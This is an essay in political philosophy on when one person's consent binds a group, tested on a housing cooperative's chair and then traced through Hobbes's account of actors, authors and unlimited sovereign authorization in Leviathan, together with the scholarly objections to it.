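# Hobbesian authorization and political theories of representation

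## What it means to consent on behalf of a group

Group consent is permission that someone gives on behalf of a larger body, as when a board agrees to a contract for its company or a village council lets researchers onto common land. The main question, which belongs to moral and political philosophy and is closely tied to law, is when one person's "yes" counts as the "yes" of a group. People ordinarily assume that it sometimes does. *Proxy Agency* (Ludwig 2017) gives examples of one agent acting through another, such as a corporation filing for bankruptcy when its lawyers file the papers, or the United States entering into a treaty when the Senate ratifies it. In other cases it clearly does not. A bus passenger who tells the driver that everyone is happy to skip the next stop can give up only their own stop.

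A housing cooperative makes a good test case, because it is large enough to have offices and small enough to picture. It has 300 members, a board of three, a chair, and a charter, the founding document that fixes its offices and rules. An outside party asks the cooperative for three things:

- (a) a new contract for the common heating plant;
- (b) the energy readings of each flat;
- (c) conversion of the cooperative into a company.

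To all three the chair replies, "We consent."

### Consent as a power

Consent in the relevant sense is a way of giving permission. Liberto's book on the subject introduces it with the example of consent to enter a home, which permits what would otherwise be trespass. Philosophers call this a normative power, meaning an ability to change what people owe one another simply by choosing to. Promising is another such power, but it usually creates a duty, whereas consent, as Dougherty's *Consent* (2021) describes it, releases people from duties.

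The mechanism is easiest to see with one householder. Until the householder consents to a visit, a visitor has a duty to stay out. The visitor owes this duty to the householder in particular, who has special standing to complain of a breach and can lift the duty at will. Once the householder consents, the visitor who walks in does the householder no wrong. In general, when X validly consents to Y's doing something, X cancels a duty not to do it that Y owed to X and that rested on a claim of X's. If Y has promised Z to keep away from the house, X's consent does not affect Z's claim. Y may also be acting badly for reasons that have nothing to do with X, for instance if Y is the lifeguard on duty and the house is a mile from the beach.

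Philosophers disagree about how consent makes an act permissible. Dempsey, a legal philosopher, thinks it creates an exclusionary permission, which allows the person who receives it to disregard certain reasons against the act. On her view, these are reasons based on the consenter's well-being, such as the pain a punch will cause. But people can wrong one another without doing any harm. Someone who borrows a neighbour's car without asking while the neighbour is on holiday, and returns it undamaged with a full tank, has harmed none of the neighbour's interests but has still wronged them. Nor does every harm require consent, since nobody needs a rival's permission to buy the last cinema ticket. It seems better to say that consent operates on claims and not directly on welfare. This matters for groups because, if only welfare counted, an outside party whose offer would purely benefit the members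 might not need anyone's consent.

### What a group adds

A single householder holds the claim, gives consent and lives with the result. In a group, different people can fill these roles, which raises three questions the householder doesn't face: who belongs to the group, who may consent on its behalf, and how far that consent extends.

It is not always clear who belongs to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* follows the philosopher Peter French in distinguishing aggregates from conglomerates. An aggregate is a collection of people, such as those at a bus stop, and any rights it has are the rights of the people in it. A conglomerate, such as a university faculty or a business corporation, has offices, rules and procedures for deciding, and it remains the same body when one person leaves and another joins. The cooperative is a conglomerate with a list of members,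 but it is still unclear whether a subtenant counts, or a member who moves in the week after the chair says yes. Ethnic and linguistic groups have no such list. They change over time, and each may belong to a larger group and contain smaller ones that also claim to be the right-holder.

Ludwig treats joining an existing organization as an act of authorization. By signing, paying or taking a membership card, the newcomer joins the other members in accepting the organization's offices and their powers, much as people accept a contract without reading the fine print. He sets aside people who join under coercion or false pretences, since their case needs more argument. That exception could apply to a housing cooperative, since people may well join because they need somewhere to live and not because they admire its charter.

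In *What are Group Speech Acts?*, Ludwig describes two ways a group can say something. Its members can speak together, as people do when they agree to meet, or the group can use a proxy, such as a spokesperson. Three hundred people can seldom speak together, so they nearly always need a proxy. *Proxy Agency* sets out the conditions for using one. The group must have authorized the proxy, and only certain acts count, in certain circumstances and within certain limits. The audience must also recognize that the proxy is acting in that role, because the arrangement holds between the group and those it deals with, as well as within the group. In *Five elements of group agency*, Pettit (2023) holds that a group can act at all only if its members accept the guidance of an authorized spokesperson or a constructed voice. Only then can the group make commitments and honour them.

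Many groups have no authorized speaker. *Defensive Harm, Consent, and Intervention* considers a state deciding whether to intervene militarily to protect an ethnic group inside another state. If the intervention should have the victims' consent, the state needs a way to tell whether they have given it when 70% approve and 30% protest, or when 20% approve and 80% refuse. Each victim has their own will, and in any realistic case they will disagree, so there is no plain fact about what "the victims" have agreed to. Reaching a verdict about the group from the individual answers requires what the paper calls an aggregation principle. A charter can stipulate one, such as simple majority rule, but the charter then needs its own authority over the people who voted no.

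The remaining difficulty is what determines which actions the consent permits, which Dougherty lists as an open question even for one person. A proxy's consent is further limited by the proxy's commission, which is what the group has authorized the proxy to do. A commission can range from delivering a set message to exercising wide discretion. Someone who gives an agent power of attorney over their investments counts as buying the shares the agent buys, even without having intended to buy those shares. When a club leaves hiring to its president and the president hires John Smith, the club has hired John Smith, though most of the members may never have heard of him. Ludwig concludes that an institution can act without all its members knowing that it is doing so. The ignorance of 299 residents would therefore not by itself invalidate the chair's consent to a heating contract, but a gap in the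 chair's commission might.

### Reporting, resembling and binding

"Speaking for" a group covers at least three activities, and the chair's "we consent" could belong to any of them.

To report is to state what the members want. Reports are true or false, and anyone with good evidence can make one, including a pollster from outside the group. A report, even an accurate one, does not change anyone's duties. If a survey found 280 of the 300 members in favour of the heating contract, the outside party would still have no contract. Even if consent is a state of mind that needs no outward expression, as some philosophers think, a survey of what members want would not show that they consent. The state of mind would have to be one of permitting, and a person can want something very much and still refuse it.

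Ten residents chosen to match the rest in age, income and family size resemble the cooperative even if they never speak. The political theorist Hanna Pitkin treated resemblance as one of several distinct views of representation. Its standard, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation*, is how accurate the resemblance is. The opinions of people who closely resemble a group are often good evidence of what the group thinks. This is probably why people treat resemblance as a way of reporting the group's views, and then as a power to agree on its behalf, which neither resembling nor reporting confers. The confusion is common outside philosophy. A housing officer asks the only young mother on a committee what "the young families" think, she gives her opinion, and the minutes record that the young families have agreed. Nobody authorized her, and she may have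 meant to speak only for herself.

Binding changes what the group owes and what others owe it, and it depends on authority. A chair with the right commission can bind the cooperative to a contract that most members dislike, but without that commission a chair can't bind anyone, even knowing exactly what all 300 members would like. The literature on group assertion (on what it takes for a company or a committee to state something) has also been moving toward authority. *Group assertion* defends the view that a group can assert a proposition even when no individual does. It treats assertion through someone with authority as the core case, alongside assertion that members coordinate among themselves. In *Authority and group assertion*, Garibay Garcia (2025) argues for a single account instead, in which every group assertion involves speakers exercising an authority to assert on the group's behalf.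 He thinks the two-part analysis misses some of the assertions that research groups make collaboratively and wrongly includes groups that are merely proxies for an individual.

That result applies only partly to consent. An assertion presents something as true, while consent gives up a claim, and someone may have authority to do one but not the other. A press officer may be entitled to announce the cooperative's plans but have no power to agree to a loan. So the chair needs authority to give up the particular claim that the outside party wants waived, not just a general licence to say "we", and we must therefore know whose claim it is.

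### Rights of the body and rights of each member

Some rights belong to a group as a unit, while others belong to each member individually, even if all the members hold the same one. The usual test is to ask whom a breach would wrong. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a librarian who turns away a member of a university infringes that member's right to use the library, not a right of the university. A nation's right to govern itself, if there is such a right, belongs to the group, since it does not reduce to the rights of individual citizens to run their own lives. In the cooperative, title to the heating plant looks like a right of the group, because a departing member cannot take away part of the boiler.

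A right that only members of a group have can belong to each member separately rather than to the group as a body. *Group rights and shared interests* gives the examples of claims to parental leave and the rights of asylum-seekers, which go only to people of a certain description but are held by each of them individually. An indigenous minority's right to fish in certain waters can also be held this way, if the law gives it to the individuals who fish. If three hundred people each hold such a right, one who waives it waives only their own.

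It is far from obvious who could waive a right that people hold jointly. The philosopher Joseph Raz described such rights as cases where no single member's interest is weighty enough to put others under a duty, but the members' interests together are. In a city with dangerous traffic, one pedestrian's interest in safe walkways could hardly oblige the authorities to build a network of them, but the interest of all the pedestrians might. The pedestrians would then hold the right together, and there need be no organization of pedestrians with a standing of its own. Sceptics go further and doubt that groups hold moral rights at all. Jan Narveson argues that only individuals literally decide or deliberate. If he is right, talk of the cooperative's title to the boiler is just a legally convenient way to describe arrangements among people.

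The distinction matters for consent because power over the body's rights does not include power over its members' rights. A university's right to sell its library building does not entitle it to consent to a search of a student's bag. "The group consented" is ambiguous in a related way. In *Group consent*, Deplazes-Zemp (2018) distinguishes three interpretations. Corporate consent treats the group as an entity that may have moral standing. Collective consent focuses on the group's role for its individual members. Participatory consent emphasizes the decision procedure, in which the affected group should take part at various stages. The chair's signature might be enough for corporate consent but not for participatory consent.

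### Why the three requests may differ

The heating contract concerns common property, so the claim seems to belong to the group. Whether the chair has the authority to sign it depends on whether the charter lets the chair sign alone or requires the board's agreement, and on whether authority to renew a one-year contract extends to a thirty-year one.

The meter readings look different. They can show when a household gets up and when it goes away, and if they leaked, the complaint would be the household's. But the cooperative may own the meters and need the readings to run the plant, and the members may have agreed to something like this when they joined. If each household does have its own claim to its readings, 299 yes votes do not obviously override the remaining household's claim.

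Conversion into a company raises a different puzzle, because the chair holds office under the charter that conversion would abolish. It is unclear whether a power that comes from a set of rules can extend to abolishing those rules. It is also unclear what the body owes to an outvoted member who joined a cooperative and would end up holding shares in a company. The chair used the same two words each time, but they may amount to valid consent in one case, an opinion about the neighbours in another, and nothing at all in the third.

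The classic theorist of authorization is Thomas Hobbes, the seventeenth-century English philosopher, for whom an "actor" speaks and an "author" owns what the actor says. Medieval assemblies had already argued over how much power a town's envoy should carry. Authorization settles who may speak, but it leaves largely open what a representative should be like or should do. Theorists of representation, such as Pitkin, address those questions but tend to assume that the group already exists. Scholars of constitutions, corporations and group agents ask how the group came to exist and what sort of thing it is, and rules for adding up members' consents depend on the answer. Computer scientists met a narrow version of the problem when they had to specify which parties' statements a machine should treat as another party's. AI systems that act for people raise it more broadly, and Singh (2022), in *Consent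 as a Foundation for Responsible Autonomy*, complained that AI research had until then applied consent without any means of representing it or reasoning about it.

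## Actors and authors in Hobbes's Leviathan

Hobbes set out his theory of authorization in chapter 16 of *Leviathan* (1651), *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*. This short chapter closes the part of the book about human beings, before he turns to the commonwealth (his word for a state). It introduces the terms he then uses to explain how subjects make a sovereign. *Hobbes on Persons, Authors and Representatives* (2007) notes that in his two earlier political works, *The Elements of Law* (circulated in manuscript in 1640) and *De Cive* (1642), he never speaks of representatives or suggests that one person can be the author of what another does.

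Hobbes had already raised the problem, however, in both earlier works, where he called a city a "civil person" and asked how an action could belong to a whole crowd. According to the historian Quentin Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, he lacked a way to tell genuine attributions from counterfeit ones. If a man at the gates announces that the city has agreed to pay a ransom, something must make it true or false that the city has agreed. Hobbes's answer in 1651 was that it depends on whether someone with the right to do so authorized the man to say it.

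### Owning an action

For Hobbes, a person is anyone whose words and actions we treat either as his own or as representing those of someone or something else. He is a natural person in the first case and a "feigned" or artificial person in the second. The cooperative's chair is a natural person when she agrees to let a plumber into her own flat and an artificial person when she signs for the heating plant on the cooperative's behalf.

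Hobbes took the word *person* from the theatre. *Persona* was the Latin for an actor's mask, and he thought it had passed from the stage to anyone who speaks for another, in courtrooms as well as playhouses. He quotes Cicero, who said that he bore three persons at once: his own, his adversary's and the judge's. Skinner adds a second likely source, the Roman law under which an owner who appointed a ship's captain or a shop manager could be liable for what that person did in the job. The theatre explains how one man's words can count as another's, but a character in a play can't be held liable for what the actor says, so Hobbes needed something like the shipowner to explain liability.

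Hobbes was inconsistent about which party is the artificial person. In *Leviathan* (1651) it is usually the representative. In *De Homine* (1658) it is the party to whom someone else's words belong, and Skinner thinks this later definition should be kept. The terms "actor" and "author" avoid this ambiguity.

When Hobbes says that an author owns an action, he means it almost literally. Just as the right to possess a thing is called dominion, he writes, the right to do an act is called authority. Someone acts by authority when he has a commission or licence from the person whose right it is. It follows that nobody can authorize an act that he has no right to do himself, which Hobbes spelled out in *De Homine*. In the case of the request for energy readings, if each household has its own claim over its readings, only the households could give the chair power to waive those claims, however carefully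 the board words her commission.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg objected to the idea of owned actions. When a master orders a servant to give money to a stranger, Feinberg said, the master may lose the same amount as if he had paid in person, but only the servant acted, on the master's behalf. Skinner replies that Hobbes needs only the weaker claim that the master must take responsibility as if he had acted. I think that reply succeeds for consent, where we want to know whose claims have lapsed rather than who spoke.

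A harder dispute concerns what the author gives away. Skinner reads authorization as a transfer in which the author hands over the right and must then leave the actor to use it. David Gauthier denies that this is a transfer in Hobbes's usual sense. For the ordinary chair of a cooperative, Gauthier's reading seems better. The cooperative can let its chair sign contracts and still sign one itself at a general meeting. Hobbes also says that the licence comes from him whose right it *is*, which suggests that the author keeps the right.

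### Contracts made through an actor

Most of what Hobbes says about the effects of authority concerns covenants, which are agreements in which at least one side promises to act later. An actor who makes a covenant by authority binds the author as if the author had made it, as far as the commission goes "but no further".

Suppose the charter lets the chair renew the heating contract for one year at a time, and she signs for thirty years. The members own only what the charter allowed. Hobbes does not say whether the contract remains valid for one year or is entirely void. A supplier who set the price for a thirty-year term might well prefer that it be void.

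The supplier should have asked to see the charter, because Hobbes holds that an outsider who deals with an actor of unknown authority does so "at his own peril". If the supplier took the chair's word, later asked for proof and got none, he may walk away, since the cooperative has given no assurance in return for his. If he knew from the start that he would get nothing but the chair's word, he has a valid contract, but it is with her. She made herself the author by offering only her own word, and for Hobbes feigned authority binds only the actor.

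This works well for contracts, because someone is left to pay, but less well for consent. If the chair falsely claims authority to release the meter readings of all 300 flats, the outside party may have a grievance against her, but at most it has gained permission to read the meter for her own flat.

Authority doesn't always protect the actor either. If he has covenanted to obey the author, and the author commands something against the law of nature (the moral rules that Hobbes thought held even without a state), the breach is the author's. But in a passage on crimes from chapter 27, reproduced in the seminar handout *Authorization* (2013), Hobbes adds that this excuses the actor only against the author, and that both are criminals to an injured third party. If members tell their chair to cheat a neighbouring building, they can't complain about her when she does it, but the neighbours can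 complain about both her and the members.

Hobbes comes closest to the cooperative in chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Political, and Private*. A "system" is any number of people joined in one interest or business, and it is regular if a man or an assembly represents it. A body politic is a system that the sovereign has set up, and its representative always has limited power. The limits come from its letters (roughly, its charter) and, on matters the letters don't cover, from the ordinary law. A cooperative chartered under state law is fairly close to this, although Hobbes would class a purely private association separately. When a sole representative goes beyond the letters and the law, the act is his own, not that of the body or any other member.

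His rules on debt are stranger. If a sole representative borrows from an outsider, he owes the debt and must pay it from the common stock if there is one, and otherwise from his own money. Members owe nothing, because a representative who could make them pay whatever he borrowed would in effect be their sovereign. If an assembly borrows, those who voted for the loan each owe the whole amount. Hobbes therefore advises members who disagree to have their dissent recorded. If the cooperative's board of three voted two to one for a loan, the two would owe the money, which would probably make people reluctant to serve on the board.

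In a company of merchants, however, every member is liable to an outsider for the whole debt, since the outsider can't be expected to know the company's private rules. A few paragraphs earlier, Hobbes used the outsider's ignorance of the letters as a reason to make only the representative pay. He may have thought that merchants who join for their own profit should carry more of the risk, but he doesn't say so. The two rules also give an outsider quite different reasons to read a charter.

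### Bridges, children and idols

An author must have the use of reason, but a person or thing can be represented without it. A church, a hospital or a bridge can have a rector, master or overseer who acts for it. Since a bridge can't authorize anyone, the overseer's authority to see to its upkeep comes from whoever owns or governs it. A guardian can act for a child, or for an adult who has lost the use of reason, on authority from whoever has the right to govern them. Hobbes says such people can't be authors while they lack reason, though he seems to allow that they may own the guardian's actions if they later judge them reasonable. The gods of the heathen held land and goods through officers whom the state appointed. Hobbes thinks an idol is nothing, so the officers' authority had to come from the state.

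Hobbes says that all these arrangements need a state, because without one nobody has settled ownership of things or dominion over people. Skinner says that in all these cases, whoever authorizes the representative must have dominion over the represented. He also finds such dominion in the state of nature, the condition of people with no government, because Hobbes later gives mothers dominion over their infants there. This is hard to reconcile with chapter 16 as written, which seems to rule out dominion without a state.

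Stage characters are a harder case. Pitkin objected that neither the character nor any third party authorizes the actor who plays a part. Skinner calls this unhistorical, since every publicly performed play in Hobbes's England needed a permit from an official called the Master of the Revels. But that permit only allowed the company to perform the play. It didn't give the player Agamemnon's right to command an army, so Pitkin's objection still seems to me partly right.

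The lesson for groups is that someone can properly act for a thing that has agreed to nothing. An overseer may sign for repairs to a bridge, even though a bridge cannot consent. Likewise, the chair may make decisions on behalf of the small children in the cooperative's flats, but only with authority from their parents or from the law, because the children cannot give her that authority, whether they stay silent or agree enthusiastically.

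### How many authors become one person

For Hobbes, a multitude, meaning many people without a common representative, becomes one person when one man or one body represents it, "with the consent of every one of that multitude in particular". The group does not exist first and then appoint someone to speak for it, because, he argues, "it is the unity of the representer, not the unity of the represented", that makes the person one.

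Before *Leviathan* introduced the vocabulary of actors and authors, Hobbes had argued in *De Cive* that a multitude has no action of its own. If a crowd takes up arms, there are as many actions as armed men, and a bystander who neither agreed nor helped has done nothing. He also denied that a multitude could own anything as a person distinct from its members. On this account, a group can hold rights only once it is a body, and it becomes a body only when it has someone to represent it. The cooperative would own its boiler only if it had a board, a chair, or some other representer.

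This point could be used against Henry Parker, a pamphleteer for Parliament in the English Civil War, who held that the people had acted as a single body in setting up their kings and could take the power back. If Hobbes is right, no such body ever existed apart from its representative, so it could not have imposed terms on him and cannot call him to account.

The representative has many individual authors rather than one collective author. Each person gives authority "from himself in particular". In the cooperative this means 300 separate grants, and a chair who has only 299 does not represent the remaining member. Ludwig's view that people accept an organization's offices by joining it would explain how newcomers make their grants without a ceremony. If the members give authority "without stint", meaning without limit, each owns everything the representative does. If they set limits, each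 owns only what he commissioned. Hobbes uses unlimited grants to make the sovereign's power absolute.

Separate grants could have separate limits, which Hobbes does not discuss. For example, 200 members might authorize the chair to deal with the boiler and share energy readings, while another 100 authorize her to deal only with the boiler. She would then speak for 300 people about the boiler but only 200 about the readings, and "the cooperative consents" would refer to different groups of members in different parts of the same agreement. A single charter with the same terms for everyone avoids this problem.

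I doubt that a single representative is enough to make many people one. A lawyer with forty unrelated clients is one representative and has the consent of each client in particular, yet the clients do not become one person. Hobbes could answer that they haven't authorized her to do anything for them in common. That seems right, but then some of the unity comes from what the authors agree to. His account of the social contract in chapter 17 explains this better. There each man gives his authority on condition that every other man does the same, which ties the authors to one another as well as to the actor. The cooperative's members are tied together in this way, unlike the lawyer's clients.

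### Votes that cancel

So far the representative has been one human being, but it may also be an assembly, which needs a single voice. Hobbes says this must be the voice of the majority, and he offers an argument that looks like arithmetic. If a board of nine votes five to four for a heating contract, each vote against cancels one vote for, leaving a single yes with nothing to contradict it. That is the only voice the board has left, so the board has said yes. In general, if *a* members vote yes and *b* vote no, the remainder is *a* − *b*. The assembly says yes if the remainder is positive and no if it is negative. If it is zero, the assembly has no voice.

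The argument assumes that all votes weigh the same. Hobbes doesn't defend this in chapter 16, and it isn't obvious for every group. People who have put different sums into a company may want votes in proportion to their money. Opposing votes cancel just as well with those weights, but the result can be the opposite.

It also assumes that there are only two options. Suppose four of the nine board members want a gas boiler, three want a heat pump and two want the old plant. If a vote for one option counts against the others, gas loses by five to four, the heat pump by six to three and the old plant by seven to two, so no option wins. The board could vote on the options in pairs, but someone would have to choose the pairs and their order, and cancelling votes against each other provides no way to make that choice.

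The most doubtful assumption is that opposed votes cancel at all. We may fairly say that a man who says yes and then no has told us nothing, but two neighbours who say yes and no have told us that they disagree. Their voices cancel only if both already count as parts of one voice, which is what the argument was meant to establish. *The Problem of the Unity of the Representative Assembly In Hobbes's Leviathan* shows that if majority opinion could unify an assembly without help, it could unify any multitude. Every crowd would then already be a small democracy and would need no representative to unify it. Parker and his allies wanted to say something close to this, which Hobbes could not accept.

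The same paper traces the difficulty to a regress. Hobbes holds that only a unified representer can unify a multitude, that an assembly can be a representer, and that an assembly is itself a multitude. So the assembly needs a representer of its own. Another assembly would need one too, while a single man would himself be speaking for everybody, leaving the assembly with no role. The paper proposes that a decision procedure, such as majority vote under suitable conditions, serve as the assembly's representer. This goes beyond anything Hobbes wrote, and it is odd to call a voting rule an actor when a person still has to count the votes. But it fits how boards work. A charter under which the board decides by majority gives three people one voice because they accepted the charter.

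Hobbes had said something like this nine years earlier in *De Cive*, where majority rule rests on agreement. Each member of the multitude must agree with the rest to take what the greater part approves as the will of all, since otherwise people who disagree would have no common will. Anyone who refuses stays outside, and the others form the city without him. This seems to me a better argument than the one from cancelling. It explains why the four who lost are bound, and it allows a group to agree on two thirds instead. But it requires somebody to have obtained the agreement. Perhaps Hobbes hoped in 1651 to justify majority rule without that requirement, as Locke did when he compared a community to a body that moves where the greater force carries it.

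The arithmetic works best for ties. An assembly with an even number of members, especially a small one, will often split equally and be "mute". Hobbes notices that a tie can still settle a question when one of the options is not to act. If judges divide equally on whether to condemn a man, they have not condemned him, and so he goes free. Their failure to absolve him does not amount to condemning him. Consent works the same way. If 150 members vote to let the outside party have something and 150 vote against, the cooperative has not given permission, and the outside party's duty is unchanged.

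Finally, Hobbes argues against the veto. Even an assembly with an odd number of members will fall mute, he argues, if each member can cancel the yes votes of all the others, and such a group "is no representative". He was thinking of government, "especially in time of war", and a simple calculation supports his argument. If each of 300 members were 99 per cent likely to agree to a proposal, independently of the rest, they would all agree only about one time in twenty.

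Hobbes's conclusion is still too strong, since he continues to call a body with an even number of members a representative just after saying that it is often mute. He also requires every member's consent to create the person but forbids the same requirement in running it. This is less inconsistent than it looks, because people who can't agree at the founding can stay out, as the dissenter does in *De Cive*, whereas a deadlocked government harms everyone. How bad it is to be mute depends on what people want from the body. A board that can't decide whether to repair the boiler in January has failed its members, but if it can't agree to hand over their energy readings, each household keeps the claim it had before and only the party that asked for the readings is worse off.

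## Hobbes's unlimited authorization and the objections to it

The cooperative's chair works under a charter backed by law. In *Leviathan. The Second Part*, Hobbes applies his account of authors and actors to people who live without a government and so have neither. He argues in chapter 17 that they cannot make themselves safe by agreement alone, because nobody can enforce what they agree. Greater numbers don't help much, since a crowd in which everyone follows his own judgment can lose to a few enemies who act together, and allies who unite for one war fall out when it is over. Hobbes says bees and ants can live together without a ruler because, unlike people, they don't compete for honour or think they could run things better.

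Hobbes's remedy is for everyone to give their strength to one man or one assembly, the sovereign, through a covenant of every man with every other. It is as if each said to each of the rest, "I authorise and give up my right of governing myself to this man", on condition that the other did the same.

The sovereign, as sovereign, is not a party to any of the subjects' covenants with one another. Hobbes says the sovereign could not have made a covenant with the people as a whole beforehand, because they were not yet one person. If he had made one with each man separately, those covenants would be void once he took power, because any act that a subject called a breach would be an act the subject had himself authorized. There would also be no judge to decide whether a breach had occurred.

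In chapter 18, *Of the Rights of Sovereigns by Institution*, people found a commonwealth by first agreeing with one another to authorize whomever the majority picks, and then voting. A man who voted for someone else is as much an author of the winner's actions as anyone, because by joining the assembly he tacitly covenanted to accept the result. A man who never joined has authorized no one, but he remains at war with the rest, who may kill him without injustice.

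### The argument that no subject can complain

From this founding Hobbes draws the conclusion that no subject can ever accuse the sovereign of injuring him. The argument runs as follows:

1. Each subject has authorized everything that the sovereign does.
2. What an actor does by an author's authority counts as the author's own act.
3. Nobody can injure himself.
4. Therefore nothing that the sovereign does can injure a subject.

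Hobbes uses "injury" to mean a wrong to someone who had a right against it, which is different from damage. A sovereign can do his subjects a great deal of damage. He can also commit what Hobbes calls iniquity, which breaks the law of nature. In chapter 21, *Of the Liberty of Subjects*, Hobbes gives the example of the biblical King David, who had an innocent man, Uriah, killed. Hobbes says that David wronged God, whose subject he was, but not Uriah, because Uriah had given David the right to do as he pleased.

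Hobbes uses the same reasoning against punishing a sovereign, since the subjects would be punishing someone else for their own actions. He also applies it to lawsuits. A subject may sue the sovereign over a debt or a piece of land if the sovereign claims it under an existing law. If the sovereign takes it by virtue of his power, the subject cannot sue, because he would be suing himself.

### Authority without limit or recall

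The argument depends mostly on the premise that each subject has authorized everything the sovereign does, which doesn't quite match the wording of chapter 17. There Hobbes has the subjects own what the sovereign does "in those things which concern the common peace and safety". This apparent limit has little effect in practice, because in chapter 18 he makes the sovereign the judge of what peace requires, including which doctrines people may teach.

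Suppose the cooperative's charter let the chair do whatever the upkeep of the building required, and made her the only judge of what that was. If she sold the boiler to pay her gambling debts, knowing that this had nothing to do with upkeep, no one would be entitled to overrule her, but she would still have gone beyond what the members authorized. A limit is a poor safeguard when only the person it binds may apply it, but that person can still break it. Hobbes's point about the missing judge therefore shows at most that subjects have nowhere to take their complaints, and they could still have legitimate ones.

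Hobbes also denies that subjects can take their authority back. Each has promised all the others to accept the sovereign's actions as his own, so if even one man objects, the rest would wrong him by deposing the sovereign. They would also wrong the sovereign by taking what they had given him. If everybody agrees, they can release one another from the promise. So if all 300 members want a new chair, the only remaining objection is that the office has become the chair's property. That fits a gift better than a commission, and whether Hobbes was entitled to treat authority as a gift is one of the main disputes about him.

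### Killing and resisting

In chapter 21 Hobbes lists commands that a subject may refuse to obey. A condemned man need not kill or maim himself, go without food or medicine, or hold still for the executioner. A suspect need not confess without an assurance of pardon. A man ordered into battle may in many cases send a capable substitute. Rebels who expect to die for their crime may join together to defend their lives until the sovereign offers them a pardon, even though their rebellion was unjust. But nobody may resist the sovereign to save another person.

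These exceptions seem to contradict the claim that each subject has authorized everything. Hobbes replies that it is one thing to say "kill me, or my fellow, if you please" and another to promise to do the killing. *Hobbes on authorization* (Green 2014) helps explain this by distinguishing liberties from claims. A person has a *liberty* to do something if he has no obligation not to do it, and a *claim* if someone else has an obligation to him. Two runners are each at liberty to win a race, and the winner does the loser no wrong. Similarly, the sovereign is at liberty to execute the condemned man, and the condemned man is at liberty to struggle but has no claim to stay alive. He can therefore have authorized his own execution and still fight it.

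It is harder to see how Uriah could have authorized his own killing. For Hobbes, nobody can authorize an act that he has no right to do himself, and the law of nature forbids a man to destroy his own life, so Uriah had no such right to give. Hobbes seems to concede this in chapter 28 of *Leviathan*, on punishment, where he writes that subjects never gave the sovereign the right to punish. By laying down their own rights, they only strengthened him to use a right that he already had. On this account the executioner still does the condemned man no injury, but the reason is that the sovereign never promised anything, not that the man authorized the execution.

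### Covenants made from fear

People set up a state largely out of fear, but Hobbes thought their covenant was still binding. A man who throws his goods into the sea for fear that the ship will sink does it "very willingly", he says, and could have refused. The same goes for a defeated man who submits to the victor in return for his life. Martin, in *Man*, relates this to Hobbes's theory that the will is the last appetite or aversion before an action. Someone facing a robber who demands his money or his life can will either one, and whichever he wills is voluntary. Skinner likewise says that for Hobbes an authorization given under coercion is genuine.

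Hobbes is probably right that these acts are voluntary in his sense, but valid consent seems to need more. A robber, unlike a storm, creates the danger in order to get the money, and this is surely part of why the victim may demand it back. Hobbes's two ways of founding a state differ in this respect. People who institute a sovereign are afraid of one another, and the man they choose may have threatened nobody, whereas a conqueror has threatened the people whose consent he claims. Someone who joins a housing cooperative because she has nowhere else to live is more like the sailor in the storm, as long as the cooperative did not cause the housing shortage.

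Hobbes holds that a captive who receives his life and bodily liberty in exchange for submission is bound, but that one whom the victor keeps in chains is not and may escape by any means he can. Both captives are afraid, but they differ in that the victor has trusted only the first. That trust may explain why the freed captive owes his captor something in return, but it does much less to explain why he should be the author of everything his captor does from then on.

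### Surrendering rights and lending them

The covenant's formula contains two verbs, "authorise" and "give up", and scholars disagree about how they fit together. David Gauthier and A. P. Martinich hold that authorization allows the actor to act on the author's rights, as a friend with permission to enter a house uses the owner's right to enter. Martinich noticed that this seems to make the covenant inconsistent, because subjects who have given up their rights have none left for the sovereign to act on.

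Skinner's view that authorization is itself a transfer of right avoids the inconsistency. A complete transfer would explain why subjects must leave the sovereign alone, but it would make it hard to see why they own his actions, since a person who sells a bicycle, for example, is not responsible for where the buyer rides it.

In other course notes at Pomona College, Green suggests a solution. Authorization sometimes extends the author's rights to the actor, but at other times it only makes the author an owner of what the actor does. Conspirators, for example, can authorize one another's crimes, although none of them has a right to break the law and so none can lend it to the others. In the same way, subjects could give up their rights and still own the sovereign's acts. Hobbes's view that an author and an actor can both be criminals in relation to an injured third party supports this reading,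 but his definition of authority as a licence from the person whose right it is counts against it.

Even if Green is right about the covenant, the argument that no subject can complain about the sovereign still has a problem. The shipowner of Roman law had to answer to outsiders for his captain, but it doesn't follow that he could have no complaint against a captain who carelessly wrecked the ship. To rule out the subject's complaint, Hobbes needs the sovereign's act to be the subject's as fully as if the subject had done it himself, which is the strong claim that Skinner gave up in answering Feinberg. The premise that nobody can injure himself may well be true, but it applies only if the sovereign's act is the subject's in that strong sense.

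Subjects would lose their grievance because they have given up their rights. If they no longer have any claims against the sovereign, he cannot infringe any, whoever owns his actions. But then it is unclear what authorization adds. Orwin (1975), in *On the Sovereign Authorization*, observes that commentators have had difficulty showing how authorization improves on the earlier versions of Hobbes's theory, which did without it. He also notes that Hobbes presents authorization as one kind of representation among others, yet uses no other kind in his political doctrine.

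The quarrel with Parliament may partly explain why authorization appealed to Hobbes in 1651, though it does not repair his argument. Skinner reports that Henry Parker had called the people the "free and voluntary Author" of all sovereignty. Authorization let Hobbes accept that the people were authors and still deny that they could take their power back. He could also use it against those who thought that kings ruled by divine right, since the sovereign's authority now came from his subjects.

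The philosopher Jean Hampton argued that people can either surrender their power to a ruler, who then holds it as his own, or lend it to him as their agent and take it back if he serves them badly. Hobbes wanted subjects to surrender their power. Hampton argued that they can only lend it, because they keep the right to preserve themselves and so must go on judging whether it is safe to obey, and will obey only while they think it is. Hobbes gives her some support when he says that subjects are obliged to obey only as long as the sovereign can protect them.

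Hobbes could reply that an obligation can lapse without anyone revoking it, as a tenancy may end when the house burns down. That reply would work if someone other than the subjects decided when protection had failed. But Hobbes leaves that decision to each man when he says that a man's obedience goes to protection wherever he sees it, in his own sword or another's. Each subject therefore seems free to treat his surrender as ended when his own life is at stake.

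### Rights without duties

Hanna Pitkin objected that Hobbes's use of the word "representative" leaves out half its meaning. People who represent others ordinarily acquire both rights, such as the right to sign for them, and duties towards them. Hobbes's sovereign has the rights but owes his subjects nothing, while they have a duty to own whatever he does. Martin quotes Pitkin's verdict that Hobbes's definition is "not so much false as incomplete", because it covers only the formal aspects of representing someone.

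Martin thinks that Hobbes's comparison with the theatre supplies what she found missing. An author may give unclear directions and an actor has to interpret his part, but spectators who know the play can tell when the performance has gone wrong, for instance if King Lear starts doing pratfalls. The comparison works well for a chair with a written commission but badly for the sovereign, because an author who has authorized everything has left no script that the performance could depart from.

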